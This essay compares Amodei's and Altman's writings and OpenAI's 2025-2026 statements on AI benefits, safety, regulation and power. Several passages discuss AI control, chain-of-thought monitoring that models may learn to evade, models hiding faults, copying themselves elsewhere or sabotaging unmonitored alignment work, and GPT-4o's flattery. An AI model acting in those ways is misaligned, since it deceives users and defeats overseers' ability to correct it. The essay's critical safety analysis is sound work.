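Of the benefits Amodei described in 2024, the "AI coach" most closely matches a risk in his 2026 essay. The coach would study a person's interactions and help them become the best version of themselves. In the 2026 essay, he describes an AI that watches someone's every move and gives them a good life without freedom. The same product could do either, depending on whose interests it serves.

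Amodei's 2026 essay still attaches no specific condition to several of his promises. He barely mentions poor countries, except to praise philanthropy that has saved lives there. In 2024 he warned that automation could make it harder for them to industrialise, but his later analysis of jobs is mostly about office work. Cures for mental illness, better crops and cheaper action on climate change all depend on people keeping control of AI, as do his other promises, but he names no risk specific to them.

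In 2024 Amodei hoped that dissidents everywhere would carry an AI that dictators were "powerless to block or censor". In 2026 he worries about "a genius in everyone's pocket" and wants companies to filter what it tells people, which makes the earlier hope harder to fulfil. One system could meet both aims, but only if companies can block weapons advice without giving governments a way to block dissent.

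### The call for binding rules

In January 2026 Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency and pass stricter laws if stronger evidence of danger appeared. By June he thought that evidence had appeared, and in "Policy on the AI Exponential" he writes that it is time for "more serious and binding regulation". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much risk leading models pose to computer security. He had given cyberattacks only a paragraph in January, because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

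His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that regulates aircraft. The compulsory outside tests would apply above a certain threshold of computing power and cover four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or reverse a model's release. Amodei would confine the blocking power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would have to report serious incidents promptly and protect their models from theft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay, eight days after OpenAI published its own plan, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

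Amodei is not quite clear about whether a company must prove its model safe or the government must prove it unsafe. He first says the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden on the company. In his list of proposals, however, the government can act if it finds the risk unacceptable, so a model whose safety nobody could determine might still go on sale.

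These tests cover only the first two of the five classes of risk in the January essay. To guard against governments seizing power, Amodei suggests that courts or a legal panel might control an off switch for autonomous weapons. For job losses, he proposes insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and, if the losses are permanent, a tax-funded basic income.

He takes the opposite approach with medicine, where he worries more that regulators will be too slow. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and he expects AI to overload these systems unless they are reformed. In 2024 he had allowed about a year per drug. Compressing a century of biological progress therefore requires faster drug approval as well as safe AI.

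### Too alarmed or too mild

Some readers distrusted the January warning because of who gave it. Quartz described it as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the warning partly a marketing message, though not an insincere one. He noted that Amodei often mentions Claude's constitution, which sets Anthropic's product apart from its competitors'.

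Kahn also questioned Amodei's forecasting record. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but the figure at most other businesses was 20 to 40 per cent. Even thezvi, who thinks the essay is too mild, put the chance of powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10 per cent.

In June, Amodei responded to criticism that he is too gloomy. He said he warns about job losses so that people can prepare, and rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing", saying people are right to think the risks are real. He still has a commercial interest, but much of his evidence consists of failures by Anthropic's own models, which would be an unusual way to promote them.

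Another worry is that the essay will encourage bad laws. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, praised Amodei's restraint but said that he loses sight of the difference between powerful AI and what Frazier calls "Boring AI". People who read only excerpts might demand the same rules for both. Frazier, who runs a law school programme on AI, also warned that expensive or vague safety rules could favour established companies and concentrate power further. The June proposal partly addresses the first concern because it applies only above a threshold of computing power. It does less about the second, since a newcomer that reached the threshold would face the same tests as Anthropic with less money to prepare.

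Critics who find the essay too mild object first to its language. thezvi thinks "autonomy risks" is a polite name for AI taking over and killing everyone, and that the term makes the danger easy to ignore. He also accuses Amodei of caricaturing the pessimists. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, who says the argument never depended on an AI having a single goal, because power would be just as useful to a system with a hundred goals as to one whose only goal was making paperclips.

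Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but Amodei also doubts that models pursue goals in such a calculating way. thezvi answers that models' humanlike quirks come from their limitations and will fade as they become more capable. Experiments on current models cannot settle this, because Amodei and thezvi disagree about whether later models will resemble them.

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom thezvi quotes, says that Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume that AI safety might be extremely difficult unless it had enough evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei says that much stronger action must wait for better evidence of danger. A partial defence is that the earlier statement was about how Anthropic should behave, while the later one is mostly about laws that bind everyone. Amodei says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept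 significant costs, but that forcing those costs on sceptics requires more. This defence is weaker for a risk that he thinks could threaten all of humanity, since the decisive evidence might come too late.

thezvi's most serious objection is one he had also made to the 2024 essay, that AI would not stay at the level Amodei describes for long. Amodei himself now writes that AI could be building its own successors within one or two years, and uses this to argue that an authoritarian country must not get there first. But when he discusses how to keep AI under control, he does not ask whether Anthropic's methods would still work after several rounds of this. His June proposal would at least make companies test for automated research before releasing a model. Those tests might come too late if a company was already using the model internally to build the next one.

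## Altman's blog essays, 2024 and 2025

Amodei wrote one long essay on AI's benefits and another on its risks, whereas Altman discusses safety alongside other subjects in short posts. He published five posts about the future of AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and he treats safety differently in each. The conditions he states most clearly mainly concern chips, energy and economic trends rather than safety.

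| Post | How Altman treats safety | What he openly makes the benefits depend on |
|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" | Risks to deal with alongside the benefits | Enough chips and energy |
| "Reflections" | A result of gradual release | Building superintelligence |
| "Three Observations" | Something to balance against individual freedom | Three economic trends continuing |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | The first step of a two-step plan | Abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance |
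| "Abundant Intelligence" | Not mentioned | AI staying on its trajectory, and enough computing power |

### Unnamed risks in "The Intelligence Age"

In "The Intelligence Age", Altman writes that superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, and that people will eventually fix the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics. Tencent News' *奥特曼发文谈智能时代* reprints the full English text after a Chinese translation.

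Altman discusses risk in two short passages. In the first, he says people must act "wisely but with conviction" because the new age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges". He concedes that it will "not be an entirely positive story", but argues that there is so much to gain that people have a duty to work out "how to navigate the risks in front of us". In the second, near the end, he says there will "also be downsides", as with other technologies, and that people should start now to maximize AI's benefits "while minimizing its harms". The only harm he describes there is disruption to jobs, and he says he does not fear that people will run out of things to do.

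In neither passage does Altman make the benefits depend on safety. In the first, he gives the size of the upside as a reason to deal with the risks, but he doesn't say that the risks could prevent the upside. In the second, he treats benefits and harms as separate quantities, one to increase and one to reduce. A reader could accept both passages and still expect the space colony even if people handled the risks badly. The passages therefore rest on an unstated assumption that people will keep control of a superintelligence.

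Altman is much more explicit about infrastructure, stating what has to happen, what follows if it doesn't, and who loses. He writes that if people do not build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich.

Altman also writes that many details remain, but "it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge", because "we will solve the remaining problems". If alignment is one of those problems, he has promised a solution without naming it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Tech, Money, and People* dismissed the promise as overhype, though its argument was mainly about how easily people could trick the models of the time.

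Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* said that many experts feared a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators, and that Altman "doesn't even bother to counter" them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* called even his mention of job losses "a cursory nod".

In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler read the post more charitably, as a plea for governments to help with power and other resources, timed for the United Nations General Assembly. That would make the omission less strange, since a request for resources doesn't need a theory of alignment. Siegler also pointed out that the forecast commits Altman to very little. Three thousand days would end in December 2032, but anything short of ten thousand could count as "a few thousand", which stretches the date to February 2052. Researchers would therefore have between eight and twenty-seven years to work out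 how to control a superintelligence.

Others suspected that Altman was pitching to investors. Axios noted that OpenAI was reportedly raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. The Algorithmic Bridge considered this explanation but doubted it because OpenAI already had more willing investors than it needed.

### Gradual release in "Reflections"

"Reflections" is mostly a history of OpenAI, but Altman also writes there that with superintelligence "we can do anything else". This time he gives a method for safety, iterative deployment, and says that "iteratively and gradually releasing" a system is the best way to make it safe. He also says it is important to lead the world in safety and alignment research and to guide that research with feedback from real use. He commits OpenAI to advancing its thinking on safety and predicts that everyone will soon see "the need to act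 with great care" while maximizing benefit and empowerment.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published about two months later, explains the reasoning behind gradual release. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with weak systems would teach developers little about the first strong one, so they could practice only by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems seemed to need. The company now expects a series of small steps, in which each system resembles the one before it and people can learn to make the next one safe by using the current one.

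The method therefore depends on the steps staying small. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Robert Trager, co-director of an AI governance institute at Oxford, doubted that they would. Trager said gradual release works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. The pace Altman forecasts would make it harder to keep the steps small. By June he was imagining AI that did ten years of research in a year, or even a month.

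Gradual release also depends on faults being visible and reversible. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, tested this condition. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes worse effects, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

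Altman's supporters can reasonably count this as a success, because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and still had the earlier version to go back to. But the fault had already reached the public. In March, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. Flattery is also easy to spot and undo. Developers would have much less chance to learn and recover if a model hid its faults or had copied itself onto other people's computers.

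Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI who blogs as thezvi, guesses in *OpenAI #10* that gradual release has been good for safety on balance so far, even though it speeds up the race between companies and gets people so used to AI that they overlook how much is changing. But he rejects the idea that developers can align a superintelligence mainly by reacting to problems in present systems.

In the post, Altman called gradual release the best way to make AI safe. He went further in a Bloomberg interview from the same period, which Zvi quotes. He said he still expected serious short-term problems with cybersecurity and biology, and long-term risks that are hard to imagine precisely, but believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". OpenAI later moved back from this position, writing in *Our principles* that it did not mean iterative deployment to be its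 "only safety strategy".

"Reflections" also does not state what would make OpenAI stop. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, feared that the company was moving towards an approach of continuing until the evidence looked bad, instead of waiting at each stage until it looked good. His example was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI now attributed that caution to its old belief in sudden jumps. Brundage, who took part in the discussions, said that the caution was never based on such a belief, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time. Nolan quotes his worry that people would now need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before OpenAI would act on their concerns.

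Altman had been clearer about stopping in an earlier OpenAI post, "Planning for AGI and beyond". He wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans". He gave no threshold then either, but he told readers that the policy of releasing systems was conditional. A reader quoted Altman's statement about changing plans approvingly in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

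Altman's sentence about alignment research matters most for any system too dangerous to learn from by releasing it. OpenAI created a team for this work, Superalignment, and dissolved it in 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never received the promised 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. In "Reflections", Altman attributes staff turnover to the company's rapid growth and does not mention the team.

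### Safety against freedom in "Three Observations"

The observations in the February post are about the economics of AI. Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

This means each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If ten times the resources raised intelligence by one step, a hundred times would raise it by two. His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His third is that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises linearly, so he sees no reason for investment to stop soon.

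Altman says the effects on society will be significant "if these three observations continue to hold true". None of the three is about whether more intelligent systems become harder to control, although that could decide whether the effects are good. His second observation implies that a dangerous ability that costs $1 million to use today would cost $1,000 in three years, so high prices would not keep it away from criminals for long.

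Altman writes that many at OpenAI expect to give people more control over the technology, including by "open-sourcing more", and accept "a balance between safety and individual empowerment that will require trade-offs". He says OpenAI never wants to be "reckless" and that some "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" will probably be unpopular. But as AGI gets closer, he wants to lean towards empowerment, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

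Treating safety as a tradeoff against users' freedom makes sense for misuse. A model that refuses every question about toxins will frustrate many chemistry students as well as a few poisoners, and someone has to decide how much frustration is acceptable. The tradeoff makes much less sense for loss of control, because an AI that nobody can correct doesn't empower anybody. Altman uses the word "safety" for both, so readers may conclude that all safety measures reduce their freedom.

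Open-sourcing also conflicts with the method he described in January. OpenAI could withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users because the model ran on the company's computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people have copies that the company cannot take back.

Altman writes, "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear," and he locates the open questions in public policy and opinion. He repeats that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly to give society time to adapt. Yet at least one technical question was still open about a month later, when OpenAI wrote that it believed more intelligent AI could help align superintelligence, "but it's not yet proven".

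Altman also asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do a couple of days' work but needs "lots of human supervision", and then a million of them. He doesn't say who would supervise them. If one person could supervise ten agents, a million agents would need 100,000 supervisors.

### The two-step plan in "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's June 2025 post is the first of these essays to present alignment as a problem that people have to solve. He opens by claiming that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and that "the takeoff has started". He then warns that even a small misalignment could cause great harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on the same system. Later he writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else.

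The plan comes near the end. "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally," Altman writes, and the best path "might be something like" this:

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term".
2. Then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

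Altman sets a very high standard for alignment. A guarantee is stronger than a good record in tests, and a robust one would have to hold in untested situations. The system must also serve what people want collectively and over the long term, which is much harder to establish than what one user wants now.

OpenAI aims for less than a robust guarantee in its own methods. In its March document, it writes that probably no single measure is the solution and that it stacks several defences to reduce the odds of a failure getting through. Suppose three defences each miss one failure in a hundred. If they fail independently, only one failure in a million gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. Stacking can make a system much safer, but showing that it guarantees safety would take a separate argument.

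Altman doesn't mention these defences or any other method. He could have cited several from OpenAI, such as using AI to help people spot flaws in a model's answers and designing ways to shut down systems that run on their own. He also gives no date for solving alignment and no test for whether it has been solved. He does give dates for abilities, saying that systems that produce novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027. Ethan Mollick, an AI commentator quoted in Faster, Please!, praised Altman and Amodei for making "very bold, very testable predictions", but Altman makes none about alignment.

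Altman puts alignment before wide distribution, but he does not say that companies should solve alignment before they build superintelligence. A company could build it first, try to align it afterwards and still be following the plan. A system that might escape control inside the laboratory would be dangerous before either step.

Altman puts the question of what "collectively" means under the second step, where he says that the sooner the world starts to discuss "how we define collective alignment, the better". But developers cannot guarantee that a system does what people collectively want until somebody has decided what that is, so at least part of this discussion belongs in the first step.

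The plan seems at odds with his claim that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". He may mean the path to more capable systems, since he has just called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", and alignment could then be one of the dark areas he says are receding fast. But an essay on OpenAI's website calls alignment "the core problem in AI research", and a reader of Altman's post would not guess that this problem might be in the part that is still dark.

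*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi's response to the post, argues that Altman's alignment plan amounts to "solve alignment". Zvi also thinks the plan's two steps conflict. If every AI acts on what people collectively want, it will sometimes have to refuse its own user, which leaves users with less freedom than Altman promises. Altman proposes that society set "broad bounds" and leave people free within them. Zvi objects that this leaves the hard questions to society. He asks who would decide the bounds, and what "society" means once AIs are the most capable minds in it.

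### Social media feeds as misaligned AI

Altman uses social media feeds as an example of misalignment. A feed's designers can measure how long someone keeps scrolling, but they cannot easily measure whether that person will be glad of it a year later. They therefore train the algorithm on scrolling time, and it learns to serve posts that hold people's attention.

The example suits a general reader because nearly everyone has used a feed, and nobody has to imagine a machine that hates people. It also shows how a system can become very good at the wrong goal because its makers chose a convenient measure of success.

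Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom Zvi quotes, found Altman's example misleading. It suggests that the danger is choosing short-term goals over long-term ones, but Lifland was most worried that people would be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, defended Altman's definition. He argued that anyone who can give an AI a long-term goal can necessarily give it some goal, so Altman had the right aim even if he was wildly optimistic about achieving it. Lifland still thought the example gave the wrong impression.

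Zvi adds that feeds are clearly aligned with the companies that run them. Those companies already know how to make feeds that serve users better, so fixing a bad feed is mostly a matter of changing incentives. Nobody has yet demonstrated a technical fix for a misaligned superintelligence. A company can also switch off a feed whenever it likes, and the feed won't try to prevent it.

The example describes a risk in OpenAI's own products. When the company explained the GPT-4o update, it admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). About six weeks later, Altman described the same fault in social media feeds, but his post doesn't mention the update.

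In September 2025 OpenAI launched its own feed of AI-generated videos in an app called Sora. Altman wrote in the launch post that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards). He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that using the app had made their lives better. If they did not, he promised that OpenAI would make significant changes, and would discontinue the service if it could not fix the problem.

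In that promise, unlike in the two-step plan, Altman names a measure, a period and a consequence, even though a video app is a much smaller danger than superintelligence. A little further down, he weakens the promise by saying that OpenAI will help people who truly just want to "doom scroll and be angry". The following month, the programme notes for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) listed accidental persuasion by AI as a greater worry for him than an intentional takeover. His choice of social media as an example fits that ranking.

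### How far brevity excuses the posts

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman told a very large audience that alignment comes before making superintelligence cheap. It would be unfair to expect a 1,700-word post to contain a research programme as well. He could have left alignment out or chosen an easier standard, but he asked for a robust guarantee, and critics can now hold him to it. OpenAI had also released increasingly strong systems for years without a catastrophe, and it quickly corrected GPT-4o when that model went wrong. Altman argues from this kind of experience when he asks readers to remember how strange the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and how manageable it had been to live through.

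James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, was broadly sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to affect productivity. He saw the post as a response to Amodei's warnings about unemployment and to Pew polling in which only 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 per cent of experts. He thought Altman was making radical change easier to accept by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but gradual. Ars Technica was less charitable and saw many of Altman's statements as sales pitches.

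Pethokoukis is sympathetic, but his historical argument is about how slowly businesses adopt new technology, which has little bearing on alignment, or whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. He also doubted Altman's timeline because he saw no sign of such rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

The record of gradual release has a similar limit, because it consists of mistakes that people survived and could correct. Even a long run of these is weak evidence about whether the first irrecoverable mistake is near. Altman writes that people can adapt "to almost anything" and that society will learn even when "some things will go really wrong". Zvi answers that nobody can adapt to some events, which he compares to decapitation.

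Zvi defends Altman on one point. Altman mentions new policy ideas for a much richer world without naming any, and Zvi thinks this may be wise, because any leader who names a painful trade-off before it is unavoidable invites attack from everyone who would lose by it. This defence works less well for alignment, where the missing information is mostly technical.

The post's brevity does not explain its tone either. Altman could have said in one sentence that nobody yet knew how to meet his standard. OpenAI had made a similar admission in March in four words, "it's not yet proven", and the post had room to compare the energy used by a ChatGPT query with that used by an oven. Altman ends with a wish, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which implies that things could go otherwise. Zvi read that line, and much of the post, as an attempt to persuade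 people that there was nothing to worry about and no need to regulate.

### Computing power without safety in "Abundant Intelligence"

Three months later, Altman published "Abundant Intelligence", a post about building data centres that states no safety condition. He wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He writes, "If AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will ..." This condition is about whether AI keeps improving, so it would be met even if AI became less controllable as it became more capable.

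Altman's other "if" concerns the supply of computing power. He writes that ten gigawatts might be enough for AI to cure cancer or to tutor every student on earth. If computing power is limited, people will have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He hopes to build ten gigawatts every ten weeks, but expects it to take years to reach that rate.

Altman repeats the promise of a cancer cure in this post but leaves out alignment, which he had said in June should come first. A construction plan isn't expected to settle the alignment problem, and regular readers of his blog had seen the June post, but someone who reads only this one will come away thinking that the obstacle is a shortage of computing power.

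Altman mentions only cancer and tutoring as competing uses for computing power. He could also have included safety, because alignment research needs computing power too. In March, OpenAI wrote that it was "exploring ways to directly improve alignment by spending compute". If the company applied the share it once promised the Superalignment team, two of every ten new gigawatts would go to that work.

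## OpenAI's two 2026 statements of purpose

In "Abundant Intelligence", Altman presented a shortage of computing capacity as the obstacle to curing cancer. In 2026 he said the main obstacle was that a few companies might end up with all the power, first in "Our principles", published on April 26, and again in a June 8 plan he wrote with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI's website titles the June plan "Built for broad benefit: our plan", while NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* called it "Built to benefit everyone: our plan". The second title is nearly the same as that of *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), an earlier post by OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, about the company's new corporate structure.

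### Concentrated power as the main danger

Altman begins "Our principles" by writing that people will do far more with AI than they could with steam engines, and that most could live more meaningful lives. He then warns that "this outcome is not guaranteed".

Altman next describes two possible futures, rather than turning to alignment, which was the first step of his plan in "The Gentle Singularity." In one, a few companies use and control superintelligence. In the other, power is decentralized among people. Altman thinks the second is much better, and says OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

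Both futures depend on people controlling the superintelligence. Altman says the companies in the first would control it, and people in the second could hardly hold power if their AI systems ignored them. He leaves out a third future, in which nobody controls it. He therefore assumes human control, without saying so, when he describes what could go wrong. He doesn't raise alignment until the fourth of his five principles.

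| Principle | Main promise | What Altman says there about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Democratization | Power stays out of the hands of the few | AI labs should not make the key decisions alone |
| Empowerment | Users get broad freedom | OpenAI will minimize harm, start cautiously and relax limits as evidence grows |
| Universal prosperity | Everyone can have an excellent life | Nothing |
| Resilience | Society deals with new risks together | Defences against pathogens and cyberattacks, safe systems, alignment |
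| Adaptability | OpenAI changes its views openly | Users may sometimes have to give up some freedom for more resilience |

heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the principles with OpenAI's 2018 charter and found less about safety and long-term risk and more about economics and power. The charter has a whole section on long-term safety, in which OpenAI commits itself to "doing the research required to make AGI safe".

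The June plan follows a similar order. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, then warn that a good future "will not happen automatically", because a new technology can concentrate power or broaden it. They set a clear safety condition when they say that powerful systems must remain "safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". But "If we get this right", near the end, comes just after they say that many people, companies and countries should hold power, so "this" most naturally refers to sharing power.

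In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) gives the best argument for ranking this danger so high. He is on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views. Like Amodei, he fears that autonomous weapons would let rulers stop depending on soldiers, who can refuse orders. He adds that data centres could produce the revenue that now comes from people's work. A government would then need nobody's consent, even if it kept holding elections. Zuckerberg made a similar argument about power that summer.

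If Ball is right, AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still lead to a terrible future, but spreading power may not be enough to prevent one. Ball warns against pretending that decentralization solves every problem, and says that a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions has the wrong balance of power. If a billion people had an AI that could help design a pathogen, and one in a million of them wanted to make one, there would be a thousand potential attackers.

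Wide access also does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since giving a billion people the same misaligned model doesn't fix the misalignment.

By September 2026 Altman had reordered his list of dangers. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he put loss of control first and concentrated power second, with a "narrow middle path" between them. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes.

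### The plainer warning of November 2025

OpenAI had been more direct about safety five months before it published its principles. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), signed by the company, calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". It says that "obviously" nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this will take more technical work.

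Unlike the opening of "Our principles", this names a safety condition and says developers should not deploy the system if they fail to meet it. Like Altman's two-step plan, though, it allows companies to build a superintelligence before they can align it.

In the November document, OpenAI also explains why it can call the risks catastrophic and still ask for light regulation. On one view, AI is a "normal technology", so society will have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. OpenAI thinks AI at about the level of late 2025 fits this view, and wants almost no extra rules for it. On the other view, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt. In that case, OpenAI expects to work closely with several governments on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. These positions are compatible, but OpenAI names no threshold for switching from the first approach to the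 second.

The two documents also list their subjects in nearly opposite orders. The November document put shared safety standards first among five recommendations and individual empowerment last, while the April document put democratization and empowerment first. The difference may reveal little about the company's priorities, because statements of purpose and lists of policy recommendations are written for different reasons. When OpenAI (2026) published its policy agenda on June 3, it repeated the five principles and then put the safety of the most advanced models first among its policy priorities.

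### Resilience as a safety strategy

Altman calls the part of the plan that deals with risk "resilience". A footnote to the June plan defines it as the organizations, systems and people that help society withstand disruptions from AI and recover from them quickly. The example is the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

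OpenAI can train its models to refuse to help make a pathogen, but an attacker may use somebody else's model. Altman therefore wants "pathogen-agnostic" countermeasures, which work against any pathogen, including new ones. Zaremba gives protective equipment and indoor air cleaning as examples in *Resilience in the age of AI*, which he wrote for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

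A model that finds software flaws could help a criminal break into a hospital's systems or help the hospital fix the flaws first. Altman wants to quickly use new models to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. He also wants to train models to help everyone write more secure programs. Zaremba adds that large companies can pay for their own defences, so the foundation expects to focus on important organizations with less money.

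Altman calls resilience an expansion of iterative deployment, in which society has to understand and adjust to each level of capability. He says this "requires time". He expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments on serious unsolved problems before going further, but he doesn't say how to tell when society is ready for the next level.

Altman then says that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company also needs to make safe systems and do "great work on technical alignment". He names no method for achieving alignment, a word that appears only twice in the text, in that sentence and the next.

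Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended primarily on solving alignment, and that the organization now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". One good reason to look beyond alignment is that a perfectly aligned model from OpenAI would not stop a criminal from using a competitor's. The foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants when he wrote. AI model safety is one of the programme's four areas, alongside biology, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

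But like gradual release, resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, as people did with car crashes. Resilience also takes time to build. Zaremba notes that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but have only years to do the same for AI.

Altman argues for releasing AI systems to learn from them, but he weakens that argument when he writes under "adaptability" that AI's behaviour will become "increasingly difficult to predict". If each system is harder to predict than the last, people will learn less about the next one from using today's.

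Resilience also depends on alignment. Pachocki wrote in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, and that those defences will require "powerful, aligned AI". A hospital that asks an AI to repair its network has to give the AI access to it, and a misaligned AI could use that access to cause harm.

### Using AI to solve alignment

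In June, Altman and Pachocki say more about how they hope to achieve alignment. They call it "a hard research problem" and argue that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. They expect that within a few years AI will determine the pace of AI research. One of the company's three main goals is therefore an "automated AI researcher", which would do more and more of the research itself.

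In his September essay, Pachocki explains why he thinks people need the help. Developers can train a model to behave well in situations they anticipate, but they need to know how it will behave in new ones. He says they have no satisfactory theory of this and are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He adds that earlier progress on alignment came alongside general progress in AI. For example, training models on human feedback made early AI assistants more useful and better behaved.

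The plan requires AI systems that are not yet fully aligned to be trustworthy enough to work on alignment. They must be good at the research and must not hide problems or sabotage the work, even when they detect no monitoring. People must also be able to tell when an AI's answer is wrong. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge part of this by saying that the automated researcher must remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", but they don't explain how OpenAI would ensure it.

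The plan is less circular than it sounds because the helper can be much weaker than the system it helps to align. A fairly safe model could help people make a slightly stronger one safe, and so on. But every step has to succeed. If developers had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each of ten generations of AI right, their chance of getting all ten right would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10).

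*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence that AI can do useful alignment research. Agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix known faults in other models, such as deception or flattery, one at a time. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The comparison favoured the agents somewhat, since each person had at most eight hours and one attempt. The experiment also used tests that humans had chosen in advance, so nobody had to rely on the agents' judgment of whether a fix worked.

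Researchers have no such tests for faults they haven't thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could convince people that a badly misaligned system was safe, even if the agents didn't intend to deceive anyone. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so researchers have to measure something related and hope it is a good guide. The agents' mistakes may also be harder to find than human mistakes. If thousands of the agents' results share one hidden error, the results will seem to confirm each other.

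OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. It avoids training models on how that reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki writes that this method is also becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything out. He hopes to improve it, partly by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals.

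The same automated researchers could also make the problem harder by speeding up everything else. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the September essay, objects that an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to a system capable of recursive self-improvement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026), who was joining the board's safety committee, says he thinks six months of fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so. That would leave very little time to check the alignment work before much stronger systems arrived.

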